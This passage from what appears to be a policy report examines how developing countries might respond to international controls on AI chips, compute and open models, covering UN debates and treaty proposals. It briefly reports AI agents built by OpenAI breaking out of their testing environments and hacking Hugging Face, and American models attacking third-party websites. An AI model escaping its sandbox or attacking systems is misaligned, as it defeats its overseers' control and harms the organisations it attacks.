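China evidently had American restrictions in mind. On the day the Assembly adopted the text, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked a proposed American rule on investment in Chinese AI, ABC News reported. China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) put the phrase about a non-discriminatory business environment in its opening sentence. Washington could accept the phrase because it regards its export controls as non-discriminatory security measures. The consensus is therefore weak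 evidence of how 140 governments would vote on chip controls.

### The Global Digital Compact and the bodies it created

In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on internet access, data and AI. They promised to help developing countries build high-performance computing capacity. An advisory body appointed by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had recommended a global fund for AI, but governments only asked him for voluntary funding options. They did not commit to relaxing export controls on chips.

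The compact also led to two bodies, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and researchers discuss how to manage AI. In an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Guterres says that the two bodies together would "provide every country a seat at the table".

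The dialogue opened in New York on 25 September 2025, and its first full session followed in Geneva in July 2026. At the opening, China's deputy foreign minister called the creation of the two bodies a significant step for global AI governance (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). Participants exchange views and the chairs sum up the discussion, but the dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. A developing country can therefore bring up export restrictions there but cannot get a decision on them.

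The United States has been much less enthusiastic, and in February 2026 it voted against appointing the panel's members. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains that the Trump administration would rather set standards in practice, by getting other countries to adopt American AI technology. Countries that adopt it get access to AI but no say in the rules that come with it.

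The scientific panel could be useful to small states, even though it would have no power to stop a control that it thought unjustified. If the chip-producing coalition proposed controls after an attack, it might rely on intelligence that it would not publish. A government without its own AI experts could ask the panel whether the claimed danger was plausible. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the panel has already described one serious incident, explaining in September 2026 how AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models.

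### The India AI Impact Summit

In February 2026 India hosted the fourth in a series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, and the first held in a developing country. The British summit concentrated on catastrophic risks, while India made wider access to AI a main theme.

At the New Delhi summit, Guterres asked for a global AI fund of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's yearly revenue. Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the final declaration, which included a voluntary charter on spreading access to basic AI resources. The declaration did not entitle any country to chips, computing time or money, and it left export controls unchanged.

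Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI at the summit too. The United States could still sign the declaration because it required no change in American policy.

India also joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, during the summit. It was asking for wider access on behalf of developing countries while improving its own through a separate arrangement with Washington. This is not dishonest, but other governments should not assume that India would turn down a good offer for their sake.

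### The Security Council in September 2025

On 24 September 2025, South Korea chaired a Security Council debate on AI. Six of the ten elected members were developing countries, and all six appear in the UN's summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

Panama made the clearest request for regulation. Its foreign minister, Javier Martínez-Acha Vásquez, wanted an international framework for developing and deploying AI that would ensure transparency, equal access and effective regulation.

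Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, wanted a global framework to limit the harm that a few countries and companies could do with their power over everyone else. He compared AI to earlier inventions, such as gunpowder, that had been used against Africans. He was arguing for controls, but ones that would apply mostly to the states and companies that lead in AI.

Other African speakers focused on the digital divide. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but only 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data, and that Africans refused to become a "lab rat" for new technology. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of digital colonialism. Guyana's foreign minister also worried that the divide would widen.

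Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, spoke mainly about war. He said the recent fighting with India had involved autonomous munitions, and that AI shortens the time leaders have to prevent a conflict from escalating. Yemen, which is not a Council member, feared what would happen if terrorists got hold of AI. A country that has been attacked with drones and missiles by an armed group may see more value in controls than one that worries mainly about its software industry.

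Guterres asked for equitable access to "AI tools, computing power, and training", according to the UN transcript. A month earlier, he had published voluntary options for financing this. South Korea makes many of the memory chips used in AI, but its president, Lee Jae Myung, was still concerned about exclusion and warned that an extreme technological divide could become a "silicon curtain".

The United States opposed the whole approach. Kratsios said it would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" and argued that overregulation would slow innovation and help tyrants. He also dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation. The debate ended without a resolution.

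### The Security Council on 23 September 2026

A year later France called a meeting that the Center on International Cooperation describes as the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it spreads expertise that can help people make biological and chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

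The heads of three AI companies addressed the meeting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made three proposals, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026):

- narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons

- better systems for evaluating what AI models can do, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) says would also let states verify one another's claims

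- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control.

The proposed ban would be the easiest of these for developing countries to accept, because almost all of them have already renounced biological weapons and Resolution 1540 already requires laws to stop private groups from making them. For the same reason, the ban would add little unless governments also agreed on what AI companies must do to prevent this use. Verification would be harder, because someone would have to decide who inspects whom.

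The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Council that developing countries should not become "mere recipients of standards and norms" that they had not adequately helped to shape. She did not oppose standards as such, and her wording would allow a government to accept strict ones if it had taken a real part in negotiating them. Her position would be much harder to reconcile with a finished text that the coalition gave her government a week to approve.

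The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026) quotes Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, as calling for "the necessary guardrails, regulations and governance frameworks". Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that he also said AI must not become a monopoly of a few.

Dar then addressed recent proposals to "pace the frontier", or slow the development of the most capable models. Nobody has yet adopted such controls, but Dar applied the old charge of technology denial to them. He warned that they could become a new form of gatekeeping, and that a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of technological exclusion if a few actors set the pace while restrictions held others back.

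Dar objected to unequal restrictions, so his position leaves room for a slowdown that also applies to the leading companies. Even that might not satisfy Pakistan, since those companies would keep their lead. He wanted all these questions to go to open UN forums with universal participation. That suggests the General Assembly or a treaty conference rather than a binding decision by the fifteen-member Security Council. In 2004, Pakistan had also resisted the Council acting as a lawmaker.

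### American opposition and China's alternative

The day before the September meeting, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* in The Indian Express. In the Council, Kratsios said the UN should help countries share good practice and build expertise at home instead of setting up a global regulatory scheme.

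He also offered something in return, saying, "We want you, our allies and partners, to share in the benefits" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). The offer was vague, and the United States would decide who counted as a partner. Singapore was a partner in Pax Silica, but the November licensing rule still covered it.

Some American allies disagreed with Washington. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and wanted a single set of global safety standards. France also wanted an international framework. The chip-producing coalition is therefore divided on this issue, and some of its members are closer to Panama's position than to that of the United States.

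American opposition also makes it hard to judge how serious other countries are about global regulation. As long as the United States is likely to veto any binding Security Council rule, governments can support regulation without considering what they would have to give up. They would have to be more specific if they faced a real draft that limited chips or open-weight models.

China supports UN rules and links them to access to technology. In December 2024 Fu told the Council that China opposed "discriminatory barriers" and imposing rules on others, China Daily (2024) reported. In September 2026 he called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and asked governments to give "equal importance to development and security". China's position suits developing countries better than the American one because it offers them both a voice and technology.

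It also suits China, which wants American chips and would rather discuss AI in a forum where the United States cannot set the terms. China also offers its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Pakistan has said it will join as a founding member. The organisation may well help its members with training and models, but it cannot supply many advanced chips while China itself is short of them.

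### What the groups of developing countries have said

Statements by groups follow much the same lines, with different priorities.

- **BRICS.** This group includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. In July 2025 its leaders issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro. They wanted the UN to have the central role, claimed each country's right to develop AI and write its own rules for it, and asked for easier access to the technology for developing countries.

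- **The African Union.** Its AI strategy of July 2024 encourages members to build their own capacity and adopt their own AI laws. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent, 20 times the amount that Guterres later requested for the whole world. Most of this money would have to come from investors and donors.

- **The Group of 77.** Together with China, it rejected technological monopolies in a declaration issued in Havana in September 2023, three years before Dar used the same argument in the Council.

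- **The Non-Aligned Movement.** It supports a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control.

Of these groups, the Non-Aligned Movement comes closest to supporting a specific binding limit, but not all its members agree. India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and a binding treaty on these weapons could restrict its own armed forces.

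A BRICS government that insists on writing its own AI rules may be as unwilling to accept binding rules from the UN as from the United States. The demands for a UN-centred system and for full control over domestic policy are compatible only if the UN rules are few or fairly general.

### Which uses they would limit

Developing countries are more willing to support binding limits on AI in weapons than on other uses of AI. In 2025, Guterres asked governments to agree by 2026 on a ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control. The Non-Aligned Movement's position is close to his.

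Pakistan has supported limits on AI in the nuclear field that would apply to Pakistan itself. At another Council debate on 24 November 2026, its representative, Syed Haider Shah, said humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons and that AI must never be used to target nuclear command systems, according to *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (News, 2026). The second rule would also protect Pakistan's smaller arsenal against a technologically stronger rival, and Pakistan was not offering to give up any civilian technology.

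Proposals to limit the power of large AI companies, such as Sierra Leone's, also have support. But none of the developing countries in the UN's summary of the 2025 debate asked for limits on who may buy chips, rent computing power or publish a model. Those are the controls the coalition would be most likely to propose after an attack, and the most likely to affect developing countries as customers.

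Open models could become the hardest issue. China's 2024 resolution recognises both their benefits and their risks, so it does not rule out restrictions. But at the 2026 meeting Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, described open models as an important way to reduce the imbalance between a few countries and everyone else. He also said that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. A ministry in a poor country could similarly argue that a ban on publishing models might leave it with fewer tools to defend its networks.

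### Which demands fit with strict controls

Whether a demand for "equitable access" conflicts with strict controls depends on how governments provide that access. If a developing country's government rents computing power from a supervised data centre abroad, the supplier can check what users do and cut off anyone dangerous. If the government receives chips to keep, the supplier loses most of that control. Renting is easier to combine with security, but it leaves the government dependent on a supplier that can end its access.

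The table therefore treats rented compute and owned compute as separate demands. The governments and officials named have mostly made the request in general terms. The last column is an assessment of how the request would fit with binding limits on chips and models.

| Demand | Who has made it | Fit with strict controls |
|---|---|---|
| A part in writing the rules | Democratic Republic of the Congo, Pakistan | Compatible, but it would slow the rules down and probably change them |
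| Training and funding | African governments, Guterres, sponsors of the 2024 resolutions | Compatible |
| Access to rented computing power | Guterres, in a general request for access to compute | Compatible if the supplier can monitor its use |
| Binding limits on autonomous weapons | Non-Aligned Movement, Guterres | Compatible |
| Limits on the power of AI companies | Sierra Leone | Compatible, if the limits also apply to the coalition's own companies |
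| Equal treatment for buyers from every country | China, sponsors of its 2024 resolution | Conflicts with controls based on lists of countries |
| An end to restrictions set by a few governments | China, Pakistan | Conflicts with a supplier regime or an American order, but not necessarily with a treaty |
| AI systems that no foreign government can switch off | Indian business leaders | Conflicts with controls that depend on cutting off access |
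| Unrestricted publication of the most capable open-weight models | Some developers and users of open models | Conflicts with a ban on publishing them |

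## Proposals that offer AI access in return for accepting limits

Researchers have designed several agreements that would combine strict controls with some of the access developing countries ask for at the United Nations. No government has adopted any of them, but officials who had to write controls quickly would probably start from an existing design.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares sharing the benefits of AI with the Nagoya Protocol, an agreement under the Convention on Biological Diversity that the paper crudely describes as a deal to pay for genetic resources. But a country that makes no AI chips has less to trade than one with rare plants or viruses. In return for AI access, it can offer little except restraint, by promising not to host dangerous work and letting inspectors check.

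### Chips only for states that comply

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement. The agency would set safety standards for frontier models, monitor compliance and promote access to AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear energy. Under the agreement, which is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply with the agency's standards.

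A state that makes no chips would have to regulate frontier training on its territory, track its advanced chips and perhaps eventually admit the agency's auditors to its data centres. The regulation would be a small burden for most developing countries, because it would apply only to training runs above about 10²⁶ operations. Tracking chips would be more work. Each chip would get a unique identity in a registry, and the last registered holder would be responsible if the chip disappeared. Later chips might contain hardware that confirms their location or lets someone else disable them.

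In return, the state could buy large numbers of chips. It might also get help with skills and computing infrastructure, since Belfield wants the agency to promote access as well as safety. He cites French proposals for a €500 million international fund and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries.

Such a state would have little say in the rules. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, probably without China, and only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea need to participate actively in the chips agreement. A state could leave by ceasing to comply, and could buy chips again if it returned to compliance. It would keep the chips it already had, but they would soon be out of date, and those with the new hardware might stop working.

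Belfield accepts that critics could say his agreement divides states unfairly, as they say of the nuclear treaty. He replies that American export controls already affect the whole market, and that his agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to regain access. This reply works well for China but poorly for India, which does not need an American licence for each shipment of chips and would have to earn access it already has.

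### Trade limits against uncertified states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies or AI projects. A country would be certified if it met international standards for overseeing AI. A country without certification would risk losing exports, because other states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions.

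A non-producing state would give up the freedom to regulate AI more loosely than the standards allow in return for continued access to foreign markets. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that certified states would have to restrict their own AI trade with uncertified ones. A country such as Malaysia would therefore also lose some AI trade by joining if an important customer stayed outside.

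The organisation would decide which states to certify. The bodies it is modelled on include the International Civil Aviation Organization, to which almost every country belongs, and the Financial Action Task Force, which has about 40 members but also rates the money-laundering controls of many other countries. Developing countries would much prefer the aviation model. A state could leave by letting its certification lapse, but its exporters would bear the cost.

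A country that exports mainly copper or coffee could probably ignore this threat, but one that assembles electronics could not. Customs officers would also have trouble telling which goods had AI somewhere in their supply chains, and a government that wanted to protect its own industries could exploit that uncertainty.

Proposals also differ in how much training computation triggers oversight. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Trager and colleagues suggest regulating models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, while other proposals for international agreements set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. All of these are stricter than Belfield's figure, and the lowest would cover small university projects in developing countries.

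### A treaty run by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, propose the most restrictive of the four designs in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until researchers know how to make it safe. They think this could take decades, and they concede that governments are not yet willing to agree to their proposal.

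Every member of the treaty would accept the same limits:

- **Training.** Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 required. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and either country's inspectors could refuse.

- **Hardware.** Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored data centre within 120 days. By MIRI's estimate, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

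- **Research.** Members would restrict research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect.

- **Inspections.** A member would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a demand from the treaty's council, up to 20 times a year.

Under these rules, the hypothetical government could finish its data centre and run existing models there for its banks and hospitals, but it could not train a new model to compete with today's best.

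The treaty's main reward for joining would be permission to own AI chips at all. Chip sales between members would be approved by default, while sales to outsiders would be refused by default. Outsiders would also need special authorisation to buy ordinary processors made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including the chips in most phones and laptops. They could still rent AI compute in member countries, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also ban this and outsiders' use of AI models.

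The draft treaty's preamble refers to preserving access to the benefits of AI, but the draft has no equivalent of the right that Article IV of the nuclear treaty protects. A developing member that wanted to make its own chips would need the council's unanimous permission to import the equipment.

That council would at first consist of the United States and China. It could invite other members to its discussions and add permanent seats later. The other members could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them, and its own amendments would take effect as soon as its members agreed. A small country could therefore join under one set of limits and later be bound by stricter ones. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI and that a small council can respond faster. Council members would, however, pay the regular budget.

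### Leaving the agreement

A country could leave MIRI's proposed treaty with 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to hand over its monitored chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable, so it would lose even a data centre it had before joining. If it later seemed to be developing superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, attack them.

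Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that governments are more likely to join an agreement they can plausibly leave, since their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. He recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. This is shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements he compares it with.

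Finke chose the notice period for leaving to suit countries that might need to resume AI development before a rival outside the agreement caught up. In his scenario, the NATO countries and China are members, and he expects them to press others to join. But a country that imports its chips gains little from leaving, however short the notice period, if its suppliers then stop selling to it.

### What the suppliers could offer

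The fourth proposal is a list of possible benefits that is not tied to a treaty. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. The paper groups the options into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the money earned from AI.

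The GovAI report leaves open what a recipient would give up, but one of its suggestions is to make access conditional on following safety rules. The provider would normally set the terms, and the recipient could withdraw by giving up the benefit. Dennis and colleagues would start immediately with low-risk options, such as paying for basic digital infrastructure, and settle the larger bargains in a forum that includes the recipients.

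The table compares the main benefits a coalition could offer. The assessments are general, and a contract or a change in technology could alter them.

| Benefit | Does it spread dangerous capabilities? | Can the provider take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered to the country | Yes, if the country has enough of them and nobody monitors their use | Not usually, unless the chips can be disabled remotely |
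| Remote use of compute | Less, if the operator checks customers and what they run | Yes, almost at once |
| Use of a model through a provider | To the extent that users can get around the safeguards | Yes, almost at once |
| Money | Not directly, though it can buy chips | Only future payments |
| Training | Somewhat, if it covers building advanced models as well as using them | No, once people have learned the skills |
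| A vote in governance | Not directly, though members could vote to loosen the controls | Only if the rules allow others to remove it |

Open-weight models, which Dennis and colleagues also list, are the extreme case. They give a country access that no supplier can end, but terrorists get the same access.

Supervised access to compute or models still leaves a country dependent on its supplier. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a partial remedy, an international Frontier AI Collaborative that would give countries legitimate access to advanced models. Countries would depend on an institution instead of one company and its government, although the institution would still need a chip supplier.

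Money has two advantages over AI access: a government can keep a payment it has received even if relations with the supplier deteriorate, and the payment does not directly help anyone build a weapon. However, much depends on where the money comes from. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) mentions the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Those profits may never arrive, so a government asked to accept limits this year cannot budget for a share of them.

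Another possible offer is membership in a joint project. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single international project to develop the most advanced AI. Countries that would otherwise have no part in the technology could influence its direction and share its benefits. The project would still have to screen its researchers for expertise and security, so a member country's own scientists might not see the sensitive work.

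### When a state would join

A simple condition shows how these benefits and penalties might affect a government's choice. The government joins if

p × A + X + S > C + F

where:

- p is the chance that the suppliers deliver the access they promise
- A is the value of that access, beyond what the country would have without the agreement
- X is the penalty the country avoids by joining, such as a loss of chips or export markets
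- S is the security that its own joining adds
- C is the cost of compliance, including inspectors, new laws and lost business
- F is the value of the options it gives up, such as training a large model of its own one day.

S, the security a country gains by joining, is small for most countries. It counts only the extra protection from the country's own membership, because if other countries' controls stop an attack, non-members are safer too. A country with many data centres could add more security by joining than one with a single half-built site.

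Suppose that the hypothetical government faces the following values. All of these numbers are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| | p | A | X | S | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted suppliers | 0.8 | 100 | 15 | 5 | 30 | 50 |
| Doubtful suppliers | 0.5 | 100 | 15 | 5 | 30 | 50 |

With trusted suppliers, joining is worth 0.8 × 100 + 15 + 5 = 100 and the costs are 30 + 50 = 80, so the government joins. With doubtful suppliers, joining is worth only 0.5 × 100 + 15 + 5 = 70 and the costs are still 80, so it refuses. The only difference is p, the probability it assigns to the access arriving, and it is indifferent when p is 0.6.

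The coalition could win back the doubtful government in three ways. It could raise p above 0.6, perhaps by delivering some of the chips before the limits take effect. It could promise access worth more than 120 instead of 100, but this would be expensive, and the government may doubt the bigger promise too. Or it could raise the penalty from 15 to more than 25. A coalition that controls the chip supply may find this last option easiest, which is why an offer of access can turn into a threat.

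The condition also helps distinguish a real benefit from an avoided penalty. If a country can buy chips today and the coalition proposes to sell only to members, continued sales belong under X. They would belong under A only if members got more or better chips than before. Most of what Belfield and Scher and colleagues offer a country like India is therefore an avoided penalty, though they present it as an incentive to join.

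The condition accounts poorly for resentment. A government might resent terms written by a foreign council and refuse a deal that would leave it better off. An analyst could add this resentment to the cost of compliance, but only by guessing how much the government would pay to avoid being told what to do.

### Objections to these bargains

The limits in these proposals usually take effect before the benefits do. Under the MIRI draft, a new member would have 120 days to put its chips under monitoring, while Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades to build. Developing countries have also had promised vaccines arrive too late to be of much use.

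Delay can reverse the decision even when the suppliers are trustworthy. If access in the example above arrives three years late, and the government values benefits 15 per cent less for each year of delay, the promised 100 is worth about 61 today. Even at p = 0.8, joining is then worth only about 69, less than the cost of 80.

The best reply is to phase in obligations and benefits together, so that the next obligation is suspended if a promised benefit does not arrive. The coalition could also start with training and funding, which it could provide without waiting for a new institution. Phasing would work for domestic regulation and chip registers, but not for an urgent ban on a dangerous model, which could not reasonably wait until the coalition had finished building data centres in Africa.

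Another objection is that access is a means of control. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefits to press weaker ones into policies against their own interests. They add that a government sharing AI for geopolitical reasons may see this leverage as an advantage. Such control could extend to hardware, since the MIRI draft allows for chips that the council could disable remotely if it could not verify compliance.

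These proposals need some power to withdraw benefits, because otherwise a state could take the chips and ignore the limits. The dispute is over who may use that power and on what grounds. In the MIRI draft, disabling chips would need the agreement of both the United States and China, which is better protection than foreign users of Claude had in June 2026, when Washington acted alone. Still, either country could block a member's medium-sized training run without the other's consent. A neutral panel, published grounds for withdrawal and a notice period would make access more dependable but would slow the response to a real emergency.

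Offering states AI access in return for compliance may also reward those that threaten not to comply. If a government gets more chips by hinting that it will host unregulated AI companies, its neighbours have a reason to make the same threat. India's nuclear exemption suggests this worry is realistic, since India has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty but got terms that looked better than those of many countries that have.

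The coalition could reduce the problem by publishing a single formula, based for example on population and income, for the benefits each complying state receives. Few developing countries could credibly threaten to build a frontier model anyway. Many could threaten to become what Belfield calls a "compute haven", a place where companies escape regulation, but they would need a supply of chips. The harder problem is that the United States prefers to negotiate country by country, as its chip deals with the Gulf states show, and a formula would stop it from giving important partners more.

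The most serious objection is that suppliers may not need to offer access at all, because refusing to sell chips costs them only the lost sales. Many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, according to Belfield, whereas each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. If a few governments can keep chips from everyone else, they can demand compliance and offer little in return.

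This may well be true for a year or two, but exclusion becomes harder as AI becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²². Sixteen H100s, few enough to escape monitoring under the MIRI draft, could train it in about nine days. A coalition would then need police and customs officers in many countries to look for small clusters, and would have more reason to offer those countries something in return. Restrictions on research could slow this trend, but they would also need wide cooperation.

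Smuggling gives suppliers a more immediate reason to offer access. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found chip diversion to be relatively small, but later trade figures for Malaysia and China suggest it has become a bigger problem. Suppliers can punish a country that tolerates smuggling, but they may get better information from one that benefits from stopping it.

### Who wrote the proposals

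People at institutions in rich countries wrote most of this work. Belfield was at Cambridge, and all four people who wrote the November 2025 draft treaty work at MIRI. No developing country's government helped draft either proposal.

The GovAI report has a somewhat broader group of eight authors, including Jake Okechukwu Effoduh, a Nigerian lawyer who teaches in Canada, and Chinasa T. Okolo of the Brookings Institution in Washington, who studies AI in Africa. But none of the eight lists an affiliation in a developing country. Okolo also contributed to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, a 19-author work from Oxford concerned with people in "Global Majority" countries whom current AI development may exclude.

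The proposals with the strictest limits had the least input from the countries that would have to accept them. Authors' nationalities and employers are a rough guide to whose interests a proposal serves, however, and a researcher from Lagos does not speak for Nigeria's government. Dennis and colleagues recommend giving low- and middle-income countries a part in all AI governance, including decisions about risk. Under the MIRI draft, those countries could attend a review conference three years after the treaty took effect.

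## How an AI-enabled attack could change governments' choices

The proposals to offer countries AI access in exchange for accepting limits assume that governments have time to negotiate. After an attack that killed several thousand people, the chip-producing coalition would want controls within weeks. Governments would be more frightened, and refusing the controls would be riskier. But the same few companies would still make the chips, and poor countries would have no more inspectors than before.

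Smaller incidents in 2026 have had a limited effect. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and that American models attacked third-party websites over the summer. Governments mostly responded with meetings. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November, where António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year". None of these incidents caused mass deaths, so they are a poor guide to what governments would do after one that did.

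### What earlier shocks did to treaty-making

Disasters have produced some international rules quickly. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had agreed two conventions, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and one on providing help after one. Governments didn't adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994, and it has no penalties for countries that break it.

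The attacks of 11 September 2001 had a similar effect. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, a counter-terrorism measure, 17 days later. Only four countries had ratified the UN convention against financing terrorism before the attacks, but it entered into force the following April. In 2002 governments agreed a security code for ships and ports. The US Coast Guard then began inspecting foreign ports and imposing extra checks on ships arriving from ports that fell short, so a port that ignored the code could lose trade with the United States.

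These agreements either required little of most countries or were backed by a threat to cut off a market they depended on. Not every crisis led to agreement. The anthrax letters of 2001 did not revive the biological weapons protocol, and the 2009 influenza pandemic did not settle the dispute over vaccines.

Governments can sign rules more easily than they can apply them. In an experiment published in 2012, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and asked about 3,700 firms in 182 countries to set up shell companies. International standards against money laundering and terrorist financing require such firms to identify their customers, but in nearly half of their replies the firms did not ask for proper identification. Firms in developing countries and tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries. Weak enforcement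 after an attack would therefore not be limited to developing countries, and some of the worst gaps could be inside the coalition.

### Developing countries divided by interest

In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) sort developing countries by what they can do in AI and what they want from it. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want to build their own capacity and to influence the rules. Southeast Asian governments prefer voluntary guidelines that keep their options open. Most African governments treat AI as a tool for development, while small island states largely adopt rules written elsewhere.

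Cai and Guan doubt that these countries will soon form a single bloc, because their capabilities, suppliers and preferences differ too much. They expect looser cooperation on particular issues, such as affordable compute and open models. Both work at Fudan University in Shanghai, and a united bloc would suit Chinese diplomacy, so their scepticism is more convincing than it would be from an American institute.

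Their categories describe normal times. After an attack, a government's answer would depend more on what the controls could cost it and what the coalition needed from it. On that basis the main groups are:

| Group | Examples | What strict controls could cost it | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries building their own models | India, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | The freedom to train larger models | Supervision of its own developers, access to its market, investment |
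| Hosts of foreign data centres | Malaysia, Indonesia, United Arab Emirates | Tenants and investment | Sites, electricity, entry for inspectors |
| Chip transit states | Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand | Trade and a reputation for easy business | Customs checks, shipping records, prosecutions |
| Countries with little compute | Most African and small island states | Cheap or free foreign models | UN votes and, in a few cases, minerals |

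Some countries belong in more than one row. Malaysia is both a host and a transit state, so it has more to offer the coalition and more to lose by annoying it.

Help with enforcement is the most useful thing that many of these countries could withhold. The coalition can write a licensing rule without Malaysia, but it needs Malaysian officials to search a warehouse in Johor.

Enforcement matters for models as well as chips. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that developers in countries such as India and Singapore could make an open-weight model more dangerous by fine-tuning it or training it further. This takes far less hardware than training a model from scratch. They suggest governments require these developers to assess the risks, report them to an agency and, in serious cases, get approval before release. The coalition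 would need India's cooperation for this even if India never trained a frontier model.

Data-centre sites and electricity give host countries some bargaining power, especially in the Gulf, where governments have both energy and money. However, a host that shuts its data centres immediately loses rent and jobs, while the American owner can build its next one elsewhere. Most countries also have few sites to withhold. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres in all of Africa, fewer than in India alone. Their count doesn't adjust for size, and most of the African sites are probably too small to matter for frontier training.

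Withholding minerals is a weaker threat than it seems. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and the price rose sharply when it suspended exports in February 2025. But cobalt goes mainly into batteries and alloys, and chips need very little of it, so an export ban would hurt carmakers long before it hurt Nvidia. China also does most of the refining.

**Labour** is weaker still. AI companies have paid workers in developing countries to label data and rate models' answers. Abungu and colleagues suggest that governments could make dangerous models more expensive to build by raising wages and taxes in this industry. A company could then move the work to another country.

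Governments can use **votes** to deny the controls legitimacy, but two votes in autumn 2026 show that support depends heavily on the proposal. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons and five opposed it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). In November, a Russian draft on civilian AI passed in committee by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

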